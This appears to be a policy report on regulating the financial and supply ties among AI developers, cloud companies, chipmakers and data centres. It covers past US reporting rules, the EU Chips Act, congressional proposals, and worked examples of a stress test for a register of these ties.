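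A cluster of that size needed roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading type at the time, depending on the precision of the calculations. At top speed, it would reach the threshold for a training run in just under 12 days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed. The department planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data, with a threshold a thousand times lower.

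Each quarter, companies would have emailed the department about any such activity planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the companies would have had 30 days to answer. The required topics were training activities, physical and cyber security, tests for dangerous capabilities, and who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2024) said the reports would help officials understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems.

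The department expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person, which is trivial for a company that can afford 50,000 AI chips.

Confidentiality was a more serious concern. The Defense Production Act bars the department from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The department still called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. If it leaked, a rival could learn when a developer's next model was due, or a hostile government could learn where the developer kept its model weights. Republicans in Congress made the more basic objection that a law about defence supplies did not justify a standing system of reports on AI.

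The proposed questions covered very little about the companies' finances. Most of the department's other surveys under the same power cover supply chains, financial performance and investment, according to the Federal Register, so it already had standard questions about many of the ties discussed here. It left them out because the executive order was about safety and security, although the draft rule allowed it to add other topics.

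### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

The Commerce Department's other proposal, from January 2024, combined instructions from two presidents. In January 2021, in the last days of his first term, President Trump used emergency economic powers to issue *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, an order against foreign hackers who rent American servers. It told the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Biden's order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models.

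The combined draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. A company with a good enough programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption. The government could also have restricted access for particular foreign customers, or for customers in countries that many hackers worked from.

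A cloud company would have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that such training would take place, so a company couldn't avoid this duty by ignoring signs of it.

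In 2021 the department had asked for views on identity checks and received 21 comments. Cloud companies had no common practice for checking identity, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. Many commenters supported keeping records, but most said new duties would be a burden. Some predicted that hackers would evade the checks or that foreign customers would move to foreign suppliers.

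The objections grew stronger once there was a draft. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the checks relied on hackers to identify themselves honestly. Hackers often use stolen credentials to pass as American customers. He also rejected the comparison with banking, because banks follow international standards on identity checks and cloud companies have none. American companies would have to set up compliance teams, which small ones could hardly afford, while most of their foreign competitors did no such checks. European privacy regulators, already suspicious of American access to data, might respond with their own restrictions.

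The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, also expressed "grave concerns" about privacy, security and the effect on its industry. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed with the aim of the proposed measures but expected them to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

These are strong objections to checking every small account, but much weaker ones to requiring reports on large training runs. A hacker may need a few servers for a day and can open another account the next. A customer that wants tens of thousands of chips for a month has to negotiate a contract, and there are so few of these customers that a cloud company can investigate each one thoroughly. The department put both duties into one draft, which exposed the training reports to criticism that was mostly about ordinary accounts. Voci himself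 recommended separate rules for the two orders.

### What the revocation left in place

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. The Commerce Department had not finalised its rule requiring quarterly reports, so companies had no continuing duty to report.

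The revocation left some of the legal basis for collecting the data in place. The Defense Production Act is a statute, and an older executive order had already given the Act's survey power to the Commerce Department. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, the department could send AI companies another survey without a new law. Trump's 2021 order also remained a basis for the identity checks, though not for the reports on training.

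The department has made little visible use of either. In April 2026, two years after the comment period closed, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the identity checks as "processing consultation". In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed the American threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as revoked.

Officials have put more effort into controlling where chips go. In 2025 the law firm Baker Botts expected a final rule on know-your-customer checks by the factories that make and package advanced chips, intended to stop banned buyers from obtaining them through other countries. The department also drafted a rule on worldwide access to AI chips, sent it to other agencies for review on 26 February 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later without giving a reason, according to Business Today's *US Withdraws Proposed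 Rule on Global AI Chip Exports* (2026).

If the department tried again, it would probably have to reconsider its threshold too. Ansari points out that existing compute rules count only the calculations used in training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that more of the progress in AI now comes after training, from changes such as giving a model better tools or more compute for each answer. A company could therefore stay below a training threshold and still have a very capable system.

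This weakness matters less for a register of ties. If OpenAI promises to buy $100 billion of capacity from Amazon, it owes the same money whether it uses the machines to train models or to answer customers' questions, so a regulator interested in the debt wouldn't need to count calculations.

### The 2021 request for chip data

The Commerce Department had better results with an earlier, less ambitious request for information. In 2021 a chip shortage was stopping carmakers' production lines, and companies blamed one another for it. On 24 September the department published questions for chipmakers and their customers and gave them 45 days to reply.

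The US Commerce Department asked chipmakers about stocks, order backlogs and delivery times. It also asked them to name the three largest customers for each main product and give each customer's share of sales. It asked chip buyers about their stocks and the products they found hardest to get. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that she would consider requiring answers if companies did not cooperate.

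Foreign chipmakers objected most to the questions about customers. A chipmaker that discloses how much one phone company buys also reveals something about that company's plans, and contracts often forbid such disclosures. TSMC replied but said it had disclosed no data about specific customers. Samsung and SK Hynix also left out sensitive information, after South Korea's government raised the matter with Washington. Companies could submit both public and confidential versions of their answers. The department posted the public versions online and released the confidential data only as combined results.

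The department received more than 150 responses and reported its findings in January 2022. The median chip buyer held 40 days' stock of important chips in 2019 but less than five days' in 2021. If a foreign chip factory closed for two weeks, a buyer with five days' stock would have to stop work for at least nine days unless it found another source. The low stocks also made it unlikely that widespread hoarding by buyers caused the shortage, though a few companies could have hoarded without much effect on the median.

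The department could calculate that median without knowing who bought from whom, but a regulator looking for concentrated debts needs names to tell whether several data centres share a tenant. TSMC withheld the kind of information that a register of ties would need.

Raimondo's threat also depended on the Defense Production Act, which her department later used for the AI survey. The department never had to test the Act against TSMC or Samsung, whose main factories are abroad. Frontier developers and most of their largest cloud suppliers are American, so the same threat would put more pressure on them.

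### The EU Chips Act

The American request gave only a snapshot, while the EU set up continuing monitoring through the European Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The European Commission works with a board of national government representatives to map the chip supply chain and watch for early signs of shortage. In normal times, the Commission relies on public and commercial data and on voluntary answers from companies.

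The Commission can compel answers only after EU governments have declared a crisis. It can then ask companies about their production capacity and the causes of disruption. It can fine companies that withhold information or give false answers up to €300,000, which is less than half a minute of Nvidia's revenue at the current rate.

The system faced a serious test in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and within weeks European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. EU governments did not declare a crisis, so the Commission had no power to compel answers.

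Better data on factories and inventories could have shown how long carmakers could keep building cars without Nexperia's chips. It would have given little warning of the shortage, which began with a dispute over who controlled the company. Nexperia's Chinese ownership was public knowledge, but few of its customers seem to have prepared for a conflict over it.

### Which ties the data would have shown

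| Effort | Outcome | Ties it would have shown | Ties it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks for compute (2023 proposal) | Never a general duty | Which large customers rent from which cloud company, and how much they use | Investments, guarantees, future purchase commitments |
| US identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024, not final by April 2026 | Foreign customers and their large training runs | Everything about American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic |
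| US quarterly reports | One survey in 2024; not final when Trump revoked the order | Who has large clusters, where they are, who holds the models | Contract terms, investments, debts, guarantees |
| US semiconductor request of 2021 | Voluntary, more than 150 responses | Chipmakers' largest customers, where companies named them | Shareholdings, loans, guarantees |
| EU Chips Act | In operation since 2023 | Bottlenecks in chip supply | Cloud contracts and the finances of AI developers |

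If the rule had been in force, the company that acquired the cluster at the Ohio campus would have reported the cluster's location and computing power. Its quarterly reports would not have included Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for the campus.

Thorough identity checks might have revealed some shareholdings. Heim and colleagues suggested investigating who ultimately owns the largest customers, as banks do for risky clients. But rules against money laundering commonly set the threshold for identifying owners at 25 per cent. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 per cent in OpenAI would just have met it. Nvidia's $30 billion investment would have bought about 6 per cent of OpenAI at the valuation Microsoft used in October 2025, and less at a higher one.

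The Commerce Department could have used the Defense Production Act to ask for much more information than it did. The Act lets the government demand information from "any person" if this is necessary for a study of defence-related industry. The department could have argued that the armed forces will depend on a few AI developers and need to know whether those developers can pay for their compute. On that basis, it could have asked the developers, and then chipmakers and landlords, its standard questions about suppliers, finances and investment.

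The Commerce Department sent its survey on training and security in the same month that the FTC sent its orders about contracts and investments, probably to some of the same companies.

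## What would a register of these ties contain, and what could it show?

The FTC's orders and the Commerce Department's survey each collected answers once. A register of ties would collect details of contracts and investments on a regular schedule, and it would include the chipmakers, landlords and lenders that the FTC left out. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed parts of such a register, but none of the main proposals lists everything each company would have to report.

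### Proposals from researchers

Lee wants the Financial Stability Oversight Council to stress-test the connections among cloud companies, chipmakers and developers, much as the Federal Reserve tests large banks. Lee is right that Congress created the Council to spot risks outside traditional banking, but doesn't say what crisis to test for or how the Council would get the contracts, which it can't demand from companies outside finance.

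The Council is also becoming more reluctant to single out companies. Guidance it proposed in March 2026 favours acting on risky activities rather than individual firms, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that the Council would, for the first time, count "impediments to economic growth and economic security" among the risks to financial stability. A stress test doesn't require the Council to designate any firm, so the guidance wouldn't rule out Lee's idea. But officials who see burdens on growth as a risk may hesitate to impose a new reporting duty on the AI industry.

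Another of Lee's proposals would have the SEC make cloud companies publish the percentage of their cloud revenue that comes from companies in which they hold shares, debt or convertible instruments (usually loans that can turn into shares). This would need no new law. Lee also wants the Commerce Department to commission independent checks on the demand for compute before it subsidises chip factories or data centres.

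Mehta's formulas measure AI models, not contracts. The main one, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies the compute used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, autonomy and reach. Autonomy compares the model's freedom to act with that of the most autonomous system in the industry. Reach compares the number of users and other systems the model could affect with the number for the most widely deployed model.

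In Mehta's example, a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The model's autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, and multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ where the strictest safeguards begin. Two further metrics cover how thoroughly experts have tested the model and how reliably it behaves safely under pressure.

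A developer that bought all its compute from one cloud provider would get the same three scores as a developer with an identical model and five providers. Mehta does list the concentration of compute as one of the grounds for naming a "Systemically Important AI Institution", and shared cloud providers as one of the channels through which trouble could spread between developers, but gives no formula for either. Mehta also wants the reports to leave out commercially sensitive information, which would probably include the prices and conditions in a cloud contract.

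The rule about partial disclosure would work well in a register, though. If a supplier said only that its guarantee was worth between $10 billion and $25 billion, the regulator would assume $25 billion, which would give the supplier a reason to be more precise.

Other researchers would rely on public disclosure instead of a confidential record. *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) argues that companies should not be able to raise huge sums while remaining private. It blames the 2012 JOBS Act for letting developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic grow so large without public accounts. Anthropic was due to list its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. A listed developer has to publish its accounts and most important contracts,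 so part of the disclosure gap may close without any new rule.

A register of ties also differs from the registers usually proposed in compute governance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number, tracking who holds it, and auditing how the largest data centres use their chips. Governments could then detect secret training runs or smuggled chips, but they would not learn who had lent money against the chips. If lenders had to report the numbers of the chips that secured each loan, a regulator could combine the two records to find out whether a borrower had pledged the same chips twice.

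### Proposals in Congress

In November 2025, Bill Foster and 21 other House Democrats asked the Council to "map exposures, close data gaps" and brief them within 90 days. Their letter (Office of Rep. Foster, 2025) lists many of the arrangements a register would need to cover, including vendor financing, long leases, revenue-sharing agreements and take-or-pay contracts for compute. They asked for a working group rather than a permanent record. The Council created one on AI the following month, but gave it the wider job of studying how AI could help or harm the financial system.

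In a January 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and three colleagues asked for a formal investigation in which the Office of Financial Research would compel data from banks, insurers, private credit funds and other lenders (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They used CoreWeave to explain why the ties are hard to follow. Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips, owns shares in the company and has guaranteed to buy its unsold capacity. OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for compute and received $350 million of CoreWeave shares as part of the deal.

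A register would list this as five entries among three companies, each with a direction and an amount. A regulator who looked up OpenAI would see that it was both a customer and a shareholder of CoreWeave. If OpenAI cut its spending, its CoreWeave shares would probably lose value just when it needed money.

In June, Warren and Richard Blumenthal turned the request for data into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The Office of Financial Research would have to collect data on AI financing and recommend ways to reduce the risks. It would also give Congress the unredacted data. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Bubble Transparency Act*, financial firms would report details of each loan or investment, including its type, size, counterparty, interest rate, term and collateral. They would also report financial details such as revenue, market value and total debt.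 Banks with less than $10 billion in assets could be exempt.

The AI Bubble Transparency Act comes closest of all the proposals to a register. Its main limitation is that the data would come from financial companies, such as the banks, insurers and funds listed in AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), so it would miss Amazon's shares in OpenAI and OpenAI's promise to buy Amazon's cloud services. The fields in PolicyRisk's summary also don't include the data centre's tenant or guarantor, although the list may be incomplete. Without those fields, a regulator couldn't tell which loans depended on the same company.

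### Who would report, and above what size

A register could cover all these ties only if developers, chipmakers, cloud companies, data-centre owners and lenders all reported to it. Ideally, both sides of a contract would report it. If a cloud company said it owned all the capacity it sold, but a rival reported renting half of that capacity to it, the regulator would know to ask for an explanation.

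Existing bills suggest several ways to decide which companies are large enough to include. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would apply its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reports. That threshold makes sense for rules about dangerous models, but it could miss a new developer that has little revenue and has promised to buy $20 billion of compute. Another House bill, H.R. 9183, would require environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Power is easy to measure, but a megawatt threshold would miss shareholdings.

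The size of the tie is a better test for a register of debts and dependencies. For example, a company might have to report once all its ties to another company totalled at least $1 billion. Nvidia's cap in Ohio works out at about $25 billion per gigawatt, so a 50-megawatt site on similar terms would involve about $1.2 billion, just above the threshold. The threshold would have to apply to the total between two corporate groups. Otherwise they could split a $3 billion contract into four of $750 million and report none of them.

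### What they would report

The table lists possible fields. Most are illustrative, because the proposals mention kinds of ties more often than they define what to record about them.

| Field | What to record | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | Amount paid, amount still conditional, share of cloud credits, votes | Illustration. Lee proposes a related figure, the share of cloud revenue from part-owned customers |
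| Purchase commitments and leases | Payments due each year, conditions, ways to cancel | Office of Rep. Foster names these contracts as a risk; the details are an illustration |
| Loans and bonds | Type, size, counterparty, interest rate, term, collateral | The Warren–Blumenthal bill, as PolicyRisk summarises it |
| Guarantees | What triggers payment, the cap, which assets they cover | Illustration |
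| Special-purpose vehicles | Owners, tenant, who controls the vehicle, who bears its losses | Illustration |
| Sources of compute | Each supplier's share, and whom that supplier rents from | Illustration. Mehta lists shared clouds as a channel for trouble |
| Influence | Consent and consultation rights, exclusivity, access to confidential data | Illustration, based on what the FTC asked in 2024 |
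| Replaceability | Time a developer needs to move; capacity a supplier could resell | Illustration |

Special-purpose vehicles need several entries because ownership can be a poor guide to risk. Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* reports that Meta has financed its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80 per cent and Meta 20 per cent. The venture raised nearly $30 billion, mostly debt, and Meta's rent will repay the investors, according to the senators' letter. If a register recorded only the owners, Meta would look like a minor participant, even though the lenders depend on its payments.

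Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted the company's decision to keep the venture off its balance sheet, but said that judging who controlled the venture was especially challenging. A regulator could record the tenant, the owners and any guarantor separately, and see who would lose money in each case, without settling that accounting question.

### How often, to whom, and what happens next

H.R. 9183 would require annual reports, which may be enough for a data centre's water use but would be too slow for guarantees, because Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio nearly quadrupled in three months. Quarterly reports would match the companies' existing accounting calendar. Also requiring them to report any new tie above $10 billion within two weeks would reveal the largest deals sooner. Both the schedule and the amount are illustrations.

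Who receives the information affects what companies can reasonably hand over. Lee's percentages would be public. Under the Warren–Blumenthal bill, detailed data would go to the Office of Financial Research and then to Congress. Under H.R. 9183, reports would be published without confidential commercial information. A register could combine these approaches by having the Office keep the contracts confidential, share them with bank supervisors and the FTC, and publish industry totals. Congress would first have to extend the Office's powers, which cover only financial companies.

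Regulators would also need to decide in advance which results deserve a closer look. Mehta borrows a useful idea from bank regulation called guided discretion. A published measure rises above a set level, and officials must then explain in public what they will do, though they can decide to do nothing. In a register, the signals might include the following (all illustrations):

- one supplier provides more than half of a developer's compute, counting capacity it supplies through others
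- a supplier could lose more than a quarter of its shareholders' equity if one developer failed
- a company's guarantees double within a quarter
- two companies report different terms for the same contract

The regulator would first respond by asking a question, such as how long the developer would need to replace its main supplier. H.R. 9183 offers a model for dealing with companies that don't report at all. Under the bill, the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask the operator to correct the failure, and it could impose a penalty if the report was still missing six months after the due date.

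### A worked example: who really supplies the compute

Suppose a developer buys 60 per cent of its compute from cloud company P, 30 per cent from Q and 10 per cent from R. All the companies and numbers in this example are invented. A standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares:

0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

The index is 1 with a single supplier and about 0.33 with three suppliers that have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. For this developer the result is about 2.2, so it is less diversified than it would be with three contracts of equal size.

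Now suppose Q rents two thirds of the capacity it sells to the developer from P. That capacity is 20 per cent of the developer's compute, so it moves from Q's share to P's. The true shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and the index rises to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, equivalent to about 1.5 equal suppliers. If P had a serious outage or a dispute with the developer, 80 per cent of the developer's compute could be at risk instead of 60.

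The developer might not know this itself. It signed a contract with Q, and Q may have no duty to name its own suppliers.

The index also depends on which layer of the industry it measures. Suppose P runs half of its 80 per cent on chips it designed, and all the other capacity uses Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then has a 60 per cent share and P has 40 per cent, so the index for chips is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A shortage of Nvidia's chips would affect the developer through all three clouds. A regulator would therefore need to calculate an index for each layer.

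There is no obvious level above which the index indicates danger. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18 (written as 1,800), but a single buyer with three suppliers can't score below 0.33. The index also doesn't measure how long the contracts last or how easily the developer can move. A score of 0.66 is less worrying if P's contract lets the developer leave in three months than if it runs for ten years. So the index is better for spotting changes and choosing which developers to question than for deciding whether a developer is safe.

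### The same example: who loses money

P also owns shares in the developer worth $40 billion, guarantees $25 billion of its debt, and sells it $60 billion of compute a year. Suppose the developer fails, its shares become worthless, and the lenders recover 40 per cent of the guaranteed debt, with P paying the rest. Suppose too that P finds new customers, at the old price, for 70 per cent of the capacity the developer was buying.

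| | Before the failure | Recovered or resold | P's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $40 billion | Nothing | $40 billion, once |
| Guarantee | $25 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion, once |
| Sales of compute | $60 billion a year | $42 billion a year | $18 billion of revenue a year |

P loses $55 billion of wealth once, on the shares and the guarantee, and $18 billion of revenue for each year that the capacity stands idle. The two figures can't simply be added, because the lost revenue depends on how long the machines are idle, and P would save some money on electricity in the meantime. Four idle months would cost P $6 billion of revenue, and three idle years would cost it $54 billion, almost as much as the one-time loss.

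Whether P could survive depends on its size. If P had $400 billion of shareholders' equity, the one-time loss would take about 14 per cent of it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that real investments of this kind are small for the companies that make them but "critical for the smaller firms receiving the investments", Asianet Newsable reports. A register should therefore compare each tie with the finances of both companies. The Warren–Blumenthal bill would collect some of the figures needed, such as total debt.

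The example also shows that Lee's percentage can be much higher than the share of cloud revenue that P could have funded itself. Suppose P's cloud business has revenue of $240 billion a year, including the $60 billion from the developer, its only part-owned customer. P would publish a figure of 25 per cent. But if P had put $12 billion of new money into the developer that year, P's money could have paid for at most $12 billion of those sales, or 5 per cent of its cloud revenue. A regulator could calculate this limit if it had the dates and amounts of P's investments.

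Lee's figure could also understate P's dependence on the developer. If P charges Q the same price it charges the developer, Q pays P $20 billion a year for capacity that the developer uses. In that case, $80 billion of P's revenue, or a third of the total, depends on the developer's business. P would leave the $20 billion out of the published figure unless it also owned shares in Q.

### What an outsider could work out

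The Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund argue in a report that circular deals make it very hard for outsiders to tell how much AI really earns, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'*. In the example, public sources would omit some of the most important figures.

| Figure in the example | What the public would probably know | What a register could add |
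|---|---|---|
| Shares of compute: 60, 30 and 10 per cent | The suppliers' names and the size of some contracts | Capacity from each supplier |
| Q rents two thirds of its share from P | Nothing, unless P or Q announced it | The rental contract |
| P's $40 billion stake | What P paid, or the value at the last funding round | Votes, conditions and cloud credits |
| P's $25 billion guarantee | The maximum, if P had to disclose it | What triggers it and which assets it covers |
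| 40 per cent recovery | Nothing | The collateral, and who else has a claim on it |
| $60 billion of sales a year | A total for the whole contract | Yearly payments and ways to cancel |
| 70 per cent resale | Nothing | P's waiting list and its contracts with other customers |

Recovery and resale are forecasts, so no company could simply report them. A register would only give the regulator better material for an estimate.

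An outsider who knew the headline figures could easily reach the wrong total. If P's contract lasts five years, newspapers would call it a $300 billion deal. Adding the stake and the maximum guarantee gives $365 billion, which is a poor measure of what P would lose. Even the $300 billion overstates the contract's present value, because the payments are spread over five years. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, five yearly payments of $60 billion are worth about $253 billion today.

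The Federal Reserve's total for off-balance-sheet obligations has the same weakness. Barr said these obligations could worsen a sell-off because nobody can easily tell where the risk is concentrated, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. The Federal Reserve can already estimate how much seven companies owe, but it would need the names on both sides of the contracts to estimate what would happen if a particular developer stopped paying.

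### How much the assumptions matter

Changing the assumptions has very different effects on P's two losses.

| Assumption | One-time loss | Revenue lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $55 billion | $18 billion |
| Shares keep a quarter of their value | $45 billion | $18 billion |
| Lenders recover only 10 per cent | $62.5 billion | $18 billion |
| P resells 90 per cent of the capacity | $55 billion | $6 billion |
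| P resells 30 per cent | $55 billion | $42 billion |
| Strong market: 70 per cent recovery, 95 per cent resale | $47.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Weak market: 10 per cent recovery, 30 per cent resale | $62.5 billion | $42 billion |

In the weak market, the one-time loss is about a third larger than in the strong market, while the lost revenue is 14 times as large. The one-time loss changes less because most of it comes from the shares, which are worthless in both cases. A regulator with limited time should therefore put more effort into estimating how much capacity P could resell than into estimating the recovery rate on the guaranteed debt.

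The loss also depends on the resale price. If P resold 70 per cent of the capacity but had to cut the price by a fifth, it would earn $33.6 billion a year from the new customers instead of $42 billion, and its lost revenue would rise from $18 billion to $26.4 billion a year.

Recovery and resale are also likely to be low together, since both depend on other companies wanting compute. P's losses therefore depend on why the developer failed. If it lost a lawsuit while demand was strong, rivals would quickly take over its capacity, and P's losses would be close to those in the strong market. If it failed because customers had stopped paying for AI, P would be trying to resell capacity to companies with the same problem. Averaging the two cases would overstate P's losses in the first and understate them in the second.

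### From a register to a stress test

The calculation for P covers only one company's direct losses. The kind of stress test Lee wants would use the register to trace losses from company to company. The regulator would calculate the losses of every company tied to the developer and check which would run out of money. It would then assume those companies failed too and repeat the calculation until no more companies failed.

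In the example, Q is more vulnerable than P. Q sells the developer $30 billion of compute a year, pays P $20 billion for rented capacity and spends $8 billion on its own capacity, which leaves $2 billion. Suppose Q's other business breaks even and its contract with P is take-or-pay. If the developer fails and Q resells 70 per cent of the capacity, Q earns $21 billion a year but still has to pay $28 billion, so it loses $7 billion a year. With $6 billion in cash, it would last a little over ten months.

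When Q failed, P would lose Q's payments as well. P could take over Q's customers on the rented machines, but 30 per cent of that capacity would still be idle, raising P's lost revenue by $6 billion a year, from $18 billion to $24 billion. Without a record of the rental contract between P and Q, a regulator would have missed both the extra loss and the ten months in which the companies could have renegotiated.

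A regulator could use the same data to test the opposite case, in which P stops supplying the developer. If the developer could move 10 per cent of its compute to new suppliers each month, it would need eight months to replace P, but a regulator that knew only about the direct contract would estimate six.

The results would become less reliable with each round, because companies react. P might cancel its chip orders, lend Q money to keep it in business, or buy the failed developer's models and run them itself. Regulators can collect contracts, but they would have to guess how companies would react. Mehta points out that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how closely the largest banks were connected, and that nobody yet has comparable measurements for AI. The first stress tests of AI companies would therefore be more useful for finding missing contracts and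 surprising dependencies, such as Q's reliance on P, than for predicting losses precisely.

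## What stands in the way of collecting the information?

The regulator in that example could see every contract, but real supervisors see much less. In December 2025 Nikolas Speer, head of banking supervision at the German financial regulator BaFin, said that AI companies were forming connections "which are hard to see into from the outside", according to PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*. He meant the shareholdings, purchases of computing power and other contracts that link developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and data centres. He warned banks that these ties create a concentration risk. BaFin can question any bank it supervises about its loans, so strong powers over banks are evidently not enough to give a regulator a clear view of these ties.

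### What company filings show

The best public evidence comes from the quarterly reports and prospectuses that American securities law requires. These filings disclose total amounts much more fully than the names of the companies involved.

The balance sheet in Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 July 2026 has a single line for what customers owe, so it doesn't show how much is due from companies that Nvidia partly owns (Nvidia, 2026). Customers owed $63.1 billion in total, about 60 days' sales. Nvidia had also gained $23.7 billion in six months from its shares in other companies, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit.

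American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 per cent of its revenue, but let it withhold the name. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia reported that two direct customers provided 23 and 16 per cent of its revenue, and identified them only by letters. Its direct customers are often manufacturers that build servers for someone else, so even their names might not reveal who uses the chips.

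CoreWeave has been more open. Its March 2025 prospectus disclosed that Microsoft provided 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue. But the roughly $104 billion of contracts it had by June 2026 is only a total, and a lender would want to know how much of it depends on customers that can't yet pay from their own income.

Oracle's report for the quarter to 30 November 2025 doesn't show which customer's payments are meant to cover which data centre. It lists $523 billion of contracted future revenue and $248 billion of leases that had not started, nearly all for data centres, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Oracle didn't break down the revenue by customer, but its $300 billion contract with OpenAI would be more than half the total. That contract reportedly runs for about five years, so Oracle could owe rent for a decade after it ends.

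Nvidia has signed leases of its own. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said they last about 15 years and start in its fiscal years 2028 and 2029, and that the company expects to pass them on to third parties (Jon Peddie Research, *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27*). Nvidia can't name those third parties in a filing if it hasn't chosen them yet. Its commitments for data-centre leases and cloud services rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the following quarter, according to ABC Color.

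### Anthropic's prospectus

For years outsiders had to piece together the finances of private developers from their partners' filings. Amazon's quarterly report, for example, recorded $8 billion of convertible notes in Anthropic, an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). In May 2026 SpaceX, which rents out AI data centres, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026).

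Anthropic (2026) announced its public prospectus on 26 October, and Protos' *LIVE* covered the company's share listing the following month. OpenAI submitted a prospectus to the SEC confidentially in June but has not published it. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that OpenAI's executives have signalled a listing in early 2027.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a private developer can leave undisclosed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that at the end of June the company had promised its suppliers at least $265.6 billion, excluding equipment leases. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its customers had contracted to pay it only about $10.8 billion. That figure understates what Anthropic will probably earn, because most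 of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use. But many of them can leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic bears most of the risk if demand falls.

The prospectus also made other companies' filings more useful. Amazon had reported roughly $578 billion in contracts for its cloud business at the end of September. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion equals about 19 per cent of that, a calculation that required both companies' filings.

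### OpenAI's disputed revenue

Without a prospectus, investors in OpenAI rely on unaudited figures. In September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. Weeks later OpenAI told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Annualised revenue often means one month's sales multiplied by 12, and each company decides which sales to include.

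Reuters' source said the gap came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's. If a business buys $100 of Anthropic's services through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the roughly $16 it pays Amazon as a cost. OpenAI leaves sales through cloud partners out of its figure.

Business Today gives a different account, in which investors took an estimate of $40 billion in August and applied the 70 per cent revenue growth that OpenAI had told them about. That gives $68 billion. The broadcaster CNBC had reported the same figure, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. CNBC's source said the number included gross revenue from partnerships. Both accounts may be partly true, but the match suggests that the higher figure came at least partly from investors' own calculation.

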